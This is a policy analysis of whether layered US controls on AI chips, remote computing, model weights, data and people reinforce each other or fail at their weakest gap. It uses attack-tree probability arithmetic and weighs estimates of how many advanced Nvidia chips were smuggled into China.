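# Defense in depth or weakest link: do layered controls on AI chips, model weights, data and people add up?

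## What is controlled, and what do the two views claim?

Building an advanced AI system takes specialized computer chips, large amounts of data and people who know how to use them. The result is a file of model weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. The United States tries to keep the best of these things from China and a few other countries, mostly through export controls, which require a government license before certain goods or technology may go abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the present effort to October 2022 and describes its growth since then as uneven. AI companies also restrict who may use their models and who may access the weights.

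Each family of controls, such as those on chips or on people, forms a layer. A layer puts one or more individual obstacles, called barriers, in front of someone who wants the technology. A route is a complete way of getting the technology, past any barriers along it. Some people who work on these controls hold that each added layer multiplies the protection, while others hold that one open route makes the other controls pointless.

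### The six layers in December 2026

**Chips.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the requirement depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent company is based, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by buying through a foreign subsidiary. In November 2026, BIS extended this layer to most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cited diversion, in which lawfully sold chips are moved to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them.

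Some chip controls have also loosened. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency judges license applications. Another rule would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until January 10, 2027.

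**Remote access** means using chips over a network, usually by renting them, without possessing them. For years BIS did not count it as an export. Since November 19, 2026, BIS has required a license for chips going to data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and the other embargoed countries. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than its own staff, had written the rule.

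**Model weights.** No export control written for model weights is in force. BIS created one in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026. The owner's security now protects a closed model's weights, backed by the ordinary laws against hacking and theft of trade secrets. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download, and Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they lose control of it when they do.

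**Access to models.** Most people use an advanced model by sending it questions over the internet, without receiving the chips or the weights. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has long not considered this an export, provided the foreign user cannot download the software and receives no code or controlled technology. The companies therefore decide whom to serve, through terms of service, regional blocks and account checks. These controls are in force as company policy, which each company can change.

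**Data.** A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data, such as health and location records, to China and a few other countries. It has little to do with the text and code that language models learn from, much of which is on the public internet. Companies treat the data they have bought or made as trade secrets.

**People.** US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. This rule is in force and long predates the AI controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind all of BIS's rules, also lets the government regulate certain high-risk activities by Americans. Companies vet their staff as well.

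The layers are therefore very unequal. The government has required licenses for chips for four years and for rented computing power for less than three weeks, but it doesn't require one for the weights, the finished product.

### "Only as strong as the weakest link"

The clearest recent statement of the weakest-link view came on January 12, 2026, when the House of Representatives debated the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS explicit power over rented computing. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler of New York, said that American export controls "are only as strong as the weakest link". The reasoning in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) is that existing law stopped the Chinese Communist Party from buying the chips but not from using them through the cloud, so the ban on buying could be sidestepped. Bill Huizenga of Michigan likewise argued that buyers should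 not be able to rent what they may not purchase.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It had not become law by June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it.

Lawler used the weakest link as an argument for adding a control, but the same premise can also be an argument against other controls. If protection equals the strength of the weakest link, and one gap cannot be closed, perhaps because China makes its own chips or a strong model is already free to download, then effort spent on every other link is wasted. Nobody in the January debate drew that conclusion, but anyone who takes the premise literally has to explain why it doesn't follow.

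Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, who also spoke for the bill, read the evidence of evasion differently. He said the controls on China and Russia were known to be working because both countries had tried so hard to get around them. Their effort is a fair sign that the controls hurt, but it is weak evidence of how much gets through, which is what matters on the weakest-link view.

### The case for layers

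The opposite view appears in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, a commentary that Chatham House, a London institute, published in April 2026. It first argues, as Lawler might have, that controls on hardware alone will largely fail because smuggling is reportedly widespread and developers keep finding ways to get more out of fewer chips. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals while export controls limited its computing power. The commentary concludes that a rival will get around any single point of control.

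Its remedy is to "govern through layers", and it proposes three of them:

- thresholds on computing power that limit who can train powerful AI
- limits on what queries a model will run, at what scale and for whom
- checks on who can reach advanced systems through the cloud

It argues that getting around all three at once is significantly harder and takes more resources than getting around one or two, provided that countries coordinate. If each country runs its layers alone, gaps open between jurisdictions, and evasion tends to happen there.

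The two sides agree that a lone control fails, but they disagree about what a rival must then do. The Chatham House argument assumes a rival who must defeat the layers together, while Lawler's assumes one who looks for the missing layer and bypasses the others. Both kinds of rival exist, and the commentary does not show that the same rival would face all three of its layers.

Defense in depth means placing several barriers one behind another so that the failure of one does not mean failure of the whole. It began as a military practice. An army that expects its front line to break prepares further positions behind it, and the attacker loses men and time at each. Nuclear engineers took over the term for reactors, where the fuel's metal casing, the sealed cooling system and the containment building enclose the radioactive material one inside the next. In 1996 an international advisory group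 on nuclear safety set out five levels of defense, from preventing faults to emergency measures outside the plant. The reactor comparison makes AI controls look better than the military one does, but it fits them less well. Radioactive material leaking from the fuel has to pass every barrier in turn, while a foreign government or a criminal group can plan a way around them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

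The United States came closest to a single layered regime in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS said the rule was needed because advanced models could help hostile governments and others with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Barath Harithas called the rule a "full-stack" approach because it covered hardware, cloud computing and the theft of weights together.

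The part on chips sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy freely. Countries under arms embargoes, including China, could expect refusal. Every other country got a quota, which Harithas puts at 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) BIS would presume approval for licenses up to the quota and refuse them beyond it. A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its country's quota, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

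These quotas were tighter than they looked. BIS counted them in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, so they covered fewer chips with each new, faster generation. Harithas calculates that a quota of 50,000 H100s covered only about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips.

Large cloud companies could get a single general authorization to build abroad, with conditions covering chips, weights, access and people. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the companies had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. They also had to meet security requirements. Harithas counts 19, including staff vetting, reports on where chips were installed, and limits on how fast anyone could draw data out of a system holding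 model weights.

The control on weights was new. BIS added it to its control list under ECCN 4E091 (an ECCN is the code for a controlled item). It applied to models that had taken at least 10^26 computing operations to train, roughly ten times the scale of GPT-4 and its contemporaries. It also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model less powerful than the best open one, however much computing had gone into it. With the second exemption, BIS accepted part of the weakest-link view, that there is no point in restricting a model's weights when a better model is free. The release of a stronger open model anywhere in the world would have automatically narrowed the control.

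BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* added a "red flag", a warning sign that a seller has to look into, for cloud providers. The flag applied when their computers would help train a model covered by 4E091, the control on model weights, for certain foreign-based customers. The layer on cloud computing therefore depended on the layer on weights, because the red flag was defined by reference to 4E091.

None of this was ever put into practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Industry and several allied governments had protested against it. Harithas had thought it more likely than not that the Trump administration would embrace and expand the rule. A year after the announcement, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*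 (2026), a decision by the auditors who work for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect, though Commerce was acting as if it had been withdrawn.

BIS ended that odd situation on November 19, 2026, when it rescinded the rule in the same document that created the new license requirement for data centers. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed the control on weights and several of the license exceptions. It kept an exception that lets chip manufacturing supply chains work without constant licensing, and it kept the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The test for rented computing also changed. Under the 2025 rule, the warning sign depended on which model the customer was training. Under the 2026 rule, the test depends on how much computing power the customer gets, so it requires no definition of a dangerous model,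 and the weights themselves are not covered.

### Three goals a rival may have

Counting layers does not measure how well anything is protected, because rivals want different things and must get past a different set of barriers for each goal.

A rival's goal might be to run a stolen model. To get the weights, it has to defeat the owner's security or recruit an insider. It then needs enough chips to run the model, whether bought, smuggled or rented, and staff who can make the model work. It doesn't need the training data, and limits on queries don't affect it once it has its own copy.

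Another goal is to train one's own model. This takes a great many chips running for a long time, as well as data and skilled people. It does not require anyone else's weights or an account with an American company, so 4E091 would not have blocked it even if BIS had enforced the rule. The controls on chips and remote access affect this goal most directly.

Last, a rival can imitate a model through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The rival sends a large number of questions to the model it wants to copy and uses the replies as training material. It does this without access to the weights file, and the main barriers are the model owner's rules on who may ask questions and how many. The rival still needs chips to train the copy, and usually a decent model to start from, which it may be able to download for free.

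The three layers in the Chatham House proposal guard against somewhat different goals. Thresholds on computing power hinder a rival that trains its own model, while limits on queries hinder one that imitates an existing one. Checks on cloud customers hinder anyone who has to rent computing power, but not a government with its own data centers. A rival with a single goal may therefore face only one or two of the three layers, and a rival that would be content with any of the goals can choose the least guarded one.

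## When do stacked controls multiply, and when does one gap undo them?

Two controls reinforce each other when a rival has to get past both, but tightening only one may achieve little if getting past either is enough. With six layers and three goals, it is easy to lose track of which case applies, and security engineers use a type of diagram to work it out.

### Attack trees and attack graphs

The usual reference for the diagram is *Attack Trees* (1999), by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. It puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, then splits those into smaller steps. Schneier's example is opening a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. Any one of these is enough, so he calls the goal an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to overhear it, which is an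 AND node because the burglar has to listen in and the owner has to say the combination aloud.

The analyst then gives each step at the bottom a value, either a price or simply "possible" or "impossible", and works upward. An AND node costs the sum of its steps, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest option. In one of Schneier's examples, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the price of opening the safe rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, presumably because hiring thugs to make threats is now cheaper than bribery.

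An attacker's monetary costs add up, rather than multiply, across barriers in sequence. An attacker who can choose between alternative routes only has to pay for the cheapest, which is the weakest-link rule. Schneier applied this rule to PGP, an email encryption program whose users worried about how long their keys should be. He concluded that key length hardly mattered, because an attacker could record the user's keystrokes instead. He compared using a longer key to planting one enormous stake and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence around the whole target would do more good.

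Schneier also warned that an analyst can overlook an attack, and that the values in an attack tree depend on who is attacking. Organized criminals resort to bribery and blackmail, for example, while bored graduate students usually don't. Similarly, a criminal group and a foreign government could have very different odds of getting past each of the same AI controls.

Trees are awkward for computer networks, where an intruder moves from machine to machine and the order of the steps matters. Sheyner and four colleagues instead used attack graphs in a 2002 paper, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). Each point in an attack graph is a state of the whole network, and each arrow is one action by the intruder. A path from the starting state to the intruder's goal is one attack route.

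Sheyner and colleagues used a program to find every such path. Their test network had two machines behind a firewall, an alarm system that watched traffic from outside, and an intruder with four techniques who wanted full control of the second machine. When they added two more machines, four more techniques and some new weaknesses, the graph grew to 5,948 points, too many for anyone to draw by hand without leaving something out.

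### Cut sets

A defender who has listed every route can look for a cut set, a set of steps that closes all the routes when blocked. Sheyner and colleagues call this a critical set. In their small network, the intruder could skip one of the four techniques, but doing so would set off the alarm. The intruder needed the other three, so the defender could have stopped the intruder by blocking any one of them.

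The smallest cut set can be found by hand when there are only a few routes, but finding it gets very hard as the graph grows. The problem is NP-complete, which means no one knows a method that is fast in every case. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* gives a faster method that finds a reasonably small cut set, with a proven limit on how much larger it can be than the smallest.

"Cut" here has its graph theory meaning, where a cut separates the start from the finish. Readers who look the term up may find the opposite meaning, which comes from fault trees, the diagrams that engineers who study accidents use to show how failures of parts combine into failure of the whole. *CutSets for ETA and FTA*, a set of lecture notes, defines a cut set in a fault tree as a group of events that together cause the failure, and a path set as a group whose absence prevents it.

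### The two formulas

Suppose that a rival has a chance p of getting past each barrier, and that the outcomes are independent, so that success at one says nothing about success at another. If the barriers stand in sequence, the rival must pass them all:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If they stand on alternative routes, the rival needs only one:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

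In the second formula, each 1 − p is the chance that an option fails. Multiplying them gives the chance that every option fails, and subtracting from 1 gives the chance that at least one works.

If a rival passes each of three barriers half of the time and must pass all three in sequence, its success rate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If each barrier instead guards a separate route to the same goal, the rival needs to pass only one, and its success rate is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, even though the barriers are just as strong.

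NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) uses the same formulas for spacecraft parts. It warns that when failures depend on one another, the chance that they all happen can be far higher than the product of their individual probabilities, so 0.125 is optimistic for layers that might fail together.

### A rival who chooses

A rival can look for the best route, unlike a failing spacecraft part. In *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) separate two easily confused measures: the chance of success for the single attack most likely to work, and the total chance of success when the attacker may try everything.

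They use the example of a thief who wants a PIN code. The thief can steal a notebook that contains it, with a 7 percent chance of success, or intercept transactions (95 percent) and then break their encryption (1 percent), for a combined chance of 0.95 percent. A thief who picks the better route therefore succeeds 7 percent of the time, one who tosses a coin between the two about 4 percent, and one who tries both about 8 percent. A defender who averages over the routes assumes the coin toss, and so underestimates any thief who knows which route is better.

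A rival who chooses a route can also switch to another when a new barrier goes up. Sheyner and colleagues invented detection odds for their test network and calculated that an intruder who always made the best choice would succeed unnoticed 20% of the time. The best plan was to break into the first machine with a technique that the alarm missed 20% of the time, then attack the second machine from there, because the alarm didn't cover traffic between the two.

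They then compared two improvements. A detector on the second machine lowered the intruder's chance only to 0.16, while a detector on the link between the machines lowered it to 0.025. The 0.025 figure matches a direct attack from outside, in which the alarm misses one step half of the time and another step one time in twenty (0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025). It seems that the intruder switches to the next-best route once the link is watched, and that this route then sets the level of protection.

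### A worked example

The same method works for AI controls. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. The rival may want to run a stolen model, train its own, or imitate another developer's model by collecting its answers.

The first two goals require large-scale computing. The rival can smuggle chips (0.3 chance of success), rent computing power (0.5) or use domestic chips (0.2). The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the chance of getting enough computing is 0.72.

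The rival also needs a model to run. It can steal weights, with a 0.2 chance of success, or use its own know-how to train a model, with a 0.8 chance. The chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the chance that at least one works is 0.84.

Computing and a model are both necessary, so multiplying these two results gives the chance of reaching at least one of the first two goals: 0.72 × 0.84 = 0.60.

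In this example, the rival can freely get the comparatively small amount of computing that imitation needs, and imitation has a 0.7 chance of success. The chance that the rival misses both of the first two goals is 0.40, and the chance that imitation fails is 0.30, so the chance of reaching at least one of the three goals is 1 − 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.88.

Now suppose that the defender closes some of these options completely.

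| Change | Chance of computing | Chance of running or training a model | Chance of any of the three goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.72 × 0.84 = 0.60 | 1 − 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.88 |
| Rental closed | 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44 | 0.44 × 0.84 = 0.37 | 1 − 0.63 × 0.30 = 0.81 |
| Weight theft ended | 0.72 | 0.72 × 0.80 = 0.58 | 1 − 0.42 × 0.30 = 0.87 |
| All three sources of computing closed | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

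Closing rental greatly hinders a rival that wants to run or train a large model, but has much less effect on one that would settle for imitation. Ending weight theft would be a considerable achievement in practice, but it hardly changes either figure because this rival usually has the know-how to train a model anyway. If a criminal group lacked that know-how and had no chance of training a model itself, ending weight theft would prevent it from achieving either of the first two goals.

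Every route to running a stolen model or training a model passes through one of the three sources of computing, so together they form a cut set for both goals. Controlling computing is attractive because the same effort works against both. But the cut set includes domestic chips, which no rule on selling or renting American chips can block. Controlling computing also doesn't stop imitation, which needs its own barrier, such as a limit on how many answers a customer can collect.

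Shared steps also cause a common arithmetic mistake. Someone might calculate the two goals separately, getting 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.14 for a stolen model and 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.58 for a home-trained one, and then combine them with the formula for alternatives. The result, 0.64, is too high because the formula assumes the rival has two independent chances to find computing. There is only one, and if it fails, both goals fail. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show the same problem with costs. In their example, one step costing 2 satisfies both halves of an attack, but a step-by-step calculation counts it twice and gets 4.

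The six ways of combining a source of computing with a source of a model also show how much the rival's behavior matters:

| Source of computing | With stolen weights (0.2) | With own know-how (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips (0.3) | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Rented computing (0.5) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Domestic chips (0.2) | 0.04 | 0.16 |

A rival that picked one of the six routes at random would have about a 0.17 chance of success. A rival that picked the best route would rent computing and train its own model, with a 0.40 chance, and one that could afford to try every route would have the 0.60 chance given earlier. If the defender closes rental, the best remaining route is to smuggle chips and train a model, with a 0.24 chance. A rival that tries only one route but would accept any goal chooses imitation, with a 0.70 chance, whether or not rental is closed. Closing rental does not reduce that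 rival's chance of success, as the weakest-link view implies.

### How much does one open route spoil?

The formula for alternatives is more exact than either slogan. Closing one option lowers the rival's overall chance by that option's chance of success times the chance that all the others fail. In the example, ending smuggling while rental stays open lowers the chance of getting computing from 0.72 to 0.60, a drop of 0.12. If the defender has already closed rental, ending smuggling lowers it from 0.44 to 0.20, a drop of 0.24, or twice as much.

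This supports Mike Lawler's argument for the Remote Access Security Act, since a control on renting makes the ban on buying worth more. In this arithmetic, an open route reduces the value of the other controls in proportion to how well it works for the rival, and makes them pointless only if it is certain to work. Ending smuggling would gain nothing if the chance that renting works were 1, but would still gain something if it were 0.5.

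That conclusion assumes a rival that tries every route. A rival that can make only one attempt, and knows the odds, will choose the route most likely to succeed, so tightening controls on the others makes no difference. Real rivals probably fall in between, because governments can pursue several routes at once but have to divide their money and attention among them.

### Chips can be counted and weights can be copied

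Yes-or-no trees leave out quantity, which matters a lot for chips. A smuggler who gets 500 chips through has beaten the export controls but has not supplied a training run that needs 100,000. The 0.3 for smuggling in the worked example therefore has to be the chance of getting enough chips for a particular goal.

Designers of on-chip controls already think this way. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that need authorization to work, aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret project with about $1 billion to spend. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that even a very capable attacker could not afford to open up and alter thousands of chips one by one. On that view, an imperfect control can still be useful as long as getting around it costs more than obeying it. For states, which can afford more, the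 paper requires only that tampering leave evidence that inspectors can find.

The rival can also gain by combining sources that are each too small. Suppose that a training run takes 100,000 chips, and that the rival can smuggle 40,000, rent 40,000 and get 30,000 from domestic factories. In a yes-or-no tree, each source falls short, so the rival fails. But together they supply 110,000 chips, which is enough. The rival might struggle to combine different chips in different places for a single training run, though it could more easily divide them up to run copies of a finished model. The defender benefits from adding up the sources too, because closing rental leaves the rival with 70,000 chips, too few for the training run, even though two sources remain open. When controls limit a quantity, blocking one source nearly always reduces the rival's total, so the claim that one gap undoes everything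 is at its weakest.

Model weights, by contrast, need to be stolen only once. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced models, points out that a model's weights amount to a single computer file, and that getting the file is functionally the same as having trained the model. The owner may not notice the theft, because the original stays where it was.

When something can be copied, each additional place that holds it gives a thief another way to get it. If ten data centers hold the same weights and a thief has an independent 10 percent chance of stealing them from each, the chance of succeeding at one or more is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Perfect security at nine of them would lower this to 10 percent, but if the tenth is badly guarded, securing the other nine hardly helps. Weakest-link logic is almost literally true here, though the thief gets only that model and not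 its successor.

A rival can imitate a model by training its own model on the original's answers. A few answers are of little use for this, so the original's owner can slow the rival down by limiting how many it collects. Once the rival has the answers, it can copy them as freely as any other file.

An attacker who plants a flaw during design or manufacture can also get past the control on every chip in a production run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this is more serious than tampering with single chips because the flaw spreads to the whole run.

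The worked example also leaves out time. Schneier wrote that security means little without asking "Secure for how long?", and a chance of 0.2 is hard to interpret without an answer. If 0.2 is the chance that someone steals the weights in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. A barrier that works well for a year may still be worth having if the model it protects is out of date by the time someone gets through.

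### Does a rival have to beat every layer at once?

The formulas can be applied to Chatham House's case for three layers: thresholds on computing power, limits on queries and checks on cloud customers. If a rival got past each layer half of the time and had to pass all three in sequence, it would succeed 12.5 percent of the time.

A rival that rents computing power to train its own model must get past the customer checks and the thresholds, so its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A rival that imitates a model faces mainly the limits on queries, so its chance is 0.5. If a rival tries both routes and needs only one to work, its chance is 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, five times the 0.125 it would have if it had to get past all three controls.

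The Chatham House claim does hold for a more ambitious rival. A company might start by imitating a leading model, then rent a very large amount of computing power to train something better. It would have to get past all three layers, and its costs would add up as Schneier's do. Whether layers multiply therefore depends partly on the rival's goal, because a goal that requires more ingredients means getting past more of the layers.

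### Has anyone drawn the tree for a whole regime?

Nobody appears to have published an attack tree for a complete system of AI controls. Existing work covers single layers. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND cataloged ways to steal model weights and described five levels of security. Proposals for on-chip controls list attacks on the hardware.

The nearest thing to a tree for a whole regime looks at the problem from the other side. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, asked how countries that had agreed to limits on advanced AI could check that everyone was complying. They started from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear inspections and divided the task into four parts:

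- Did each country really use its computing power in the way it reported?
- Did the reported activity follow the rules?
- Did its known data centers do any large-scale work that it did not report?
- Does it have large collections of AI chips that nobody knows about?

Because an inspector has to answer all four questions, a country can cheat by fooling the inspector on only one. Baker and colleagues conclude that a rational cheat would choose the part where it is least likely to get caught, so the whole is only as strong as its weakest part.

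They then propose six "layers", in a stricter sense than the Chatham House one. One layer consists of security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Each layer must include a method for all four parts, so that a full version could in principle catch any violation by itself. A country hiding a data center would then have to evade every layer's method of finding it. If three layers each caught it half the time, independently of one another, it would escape 12.5 percent of the time. The layers multiply because each one covers every route, unlike the three in the Chatham House proposal or the present controls on chips, weights and people.

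The design is still mostly a proposal. Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as "largely independent", but expect countries to find ways around the technical ones until researchers have made substantial progress. They also acknowledge that their weakest-part rule doesn't account for a country committing violations in several parts at once, each too small to matter alone.

Their assumptions limit how far the result applies to export controls. They consider only activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They leave out how to punish or stop a violator, and they don't necessarily cover the general cybersecurity of AI companies, which is the main defense against the theft of model weights. A rival that copied a model's answers and trained on a few hundred chips could stay below that threshold.

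## How much restricted hardware gets past chip export controls?

China gets advanced AI chips from smugglers who divert them through other countries, from sales licensed by BIS, and from its own chipmakers. Chinese companies also rent chips that stay abroad, which matter here only because some estimates include them.

### Diversion through third countries

A diversion usually starts when a company outside China orders Nvidia servers, supposedly for its own use. Until November 2026, a buyer in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand generally needed no US license unless its parent company was Chinese, so the main barrier was the seller's checks on its customers.

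Those checks often failed. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that in most of the alleged cases a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had a clear use for. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. A Bangkok firm had reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity in a country that has only a few hundred. In another case, a broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to the site to check that the equipment was properly installed, yet the chips still appear on the research group Epoch AI's list of smuggling allegations.

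The servers then have to leave the transit country. Malaysia has required a permit for shipping American AI chips onward since 2025, and smugglers get around it by mislabeling the cargo. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) describes the seizure of 72 servers, worth about 13 million US dollars, declared as computer components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a similar seizure in October of servers declared as "electric components".

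Once the chips reach China, hardly any barriers remain. Chinese law does not forbid selling them, so dealers can look for customers openly. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found Chinese companies that offer to send the chips on to Russia.

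C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found that public universities and research institutes in China bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. The chips were bundled into larger contracts. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It could count only chips that documents named, so its figures show that the route exists but give little indication of its size.

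### Estimating the size of a hidden trade

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has the most detailed public estimate, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips are diverted from the lawful supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total both from diversions and from sales.

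For the first end, Epoch AI listed the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The scaling affects the estimate most. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and journalists detect a quarter of the trade, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

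For its second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. It had a rough count of dealers from reporters, but annual sales per dealer could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips. After allowing for buyers who deal with smugglers directly, Epoch AI arrived at about 700,000 chips. It then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

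Other estimates are similar. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on an earlier estimate for 2024 that Grunewald and Tim Fist made at the Center for a New American Security.

Customs records offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI values the Super Micro servers, which amount to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, at $2.5 billion. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate covers only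 one transit country, so it is well within Epoch AI's range. The comparison misses any hardware that smugglers also mislabeled on arrival in China, and it wrongly counts any ordinary servers in the gap as restricted hardware.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found a much wider gap between China's and Taiwan's trade figures. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Bookkeeping explains most of the gap, since China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it went next. A server made in Taiwan and sent on from Malaysia counts as Taiwanese when it reaches China. The gap therefore shows that servers travel through other countries, but not that they contain restricted chips.

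Nanos and colleagues infer from price that the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia are not ordinary machines. They cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers. The researchers estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If that is right, the two Malaysian seizures, worth about $25 million together, amounted to less than a quarter of one percent of it. Some of the Taiwanese gap may reflect lawful trade, though, because Nvidia's licensed H200 chips are also made in Taiwan and go to China by way of the United States.

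Nanos and colleagues also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. This figure seems to rest on the firm's private data, which show more chips leaving the factories than known data centers outside China have installed. Chips in a warehouse, or in a data center the firm doesn't know about, could be mistaken for smuggled ones.

The 1.5-gigawatt estimate is much closer to Epoch AI's than it first appears, but comparing them requires converting electricity into chips. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. Newer chips do more with the same power, and with a mix like the one in the Super Micro case the total could be close to two million H100-equivalents. That is well above Epoch AI's central estimate, but it covers almost another year. At the Super Micro price,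 $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and adding those to Epoch AI's 660,000 gives about 1.3 million.

According to Grunewald, smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's estimate is lower, at about a third, because it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in Chinese AI models. BIS has never allowed Blackwell sales to China. But a trace in a model can't show how many chips the developer used, or whether those chips were in China or in a rented data center in Malaysia.

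### What the companies deny

One AI chip smuggling case on Epoch AI's list ended in a plea deal covering 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of such smuggling, but that general claim is no longer tenable. Most of the other allegations on the list are still unproven. The chief executive of Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company that accounts for about 10,000 of the listed chips, has pleaded not guilty.

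One of Nvidia's denials, if correct, would cut the list's total of 282,000 H100-equivalents by nearly 40 percent. About 111,000 of those H100-equivalents are chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, another Singaporean company, which denies smuggling. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, without saying how many were in the warehouses it had newly visited. Epoch AI's estimate would fall by less, because Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

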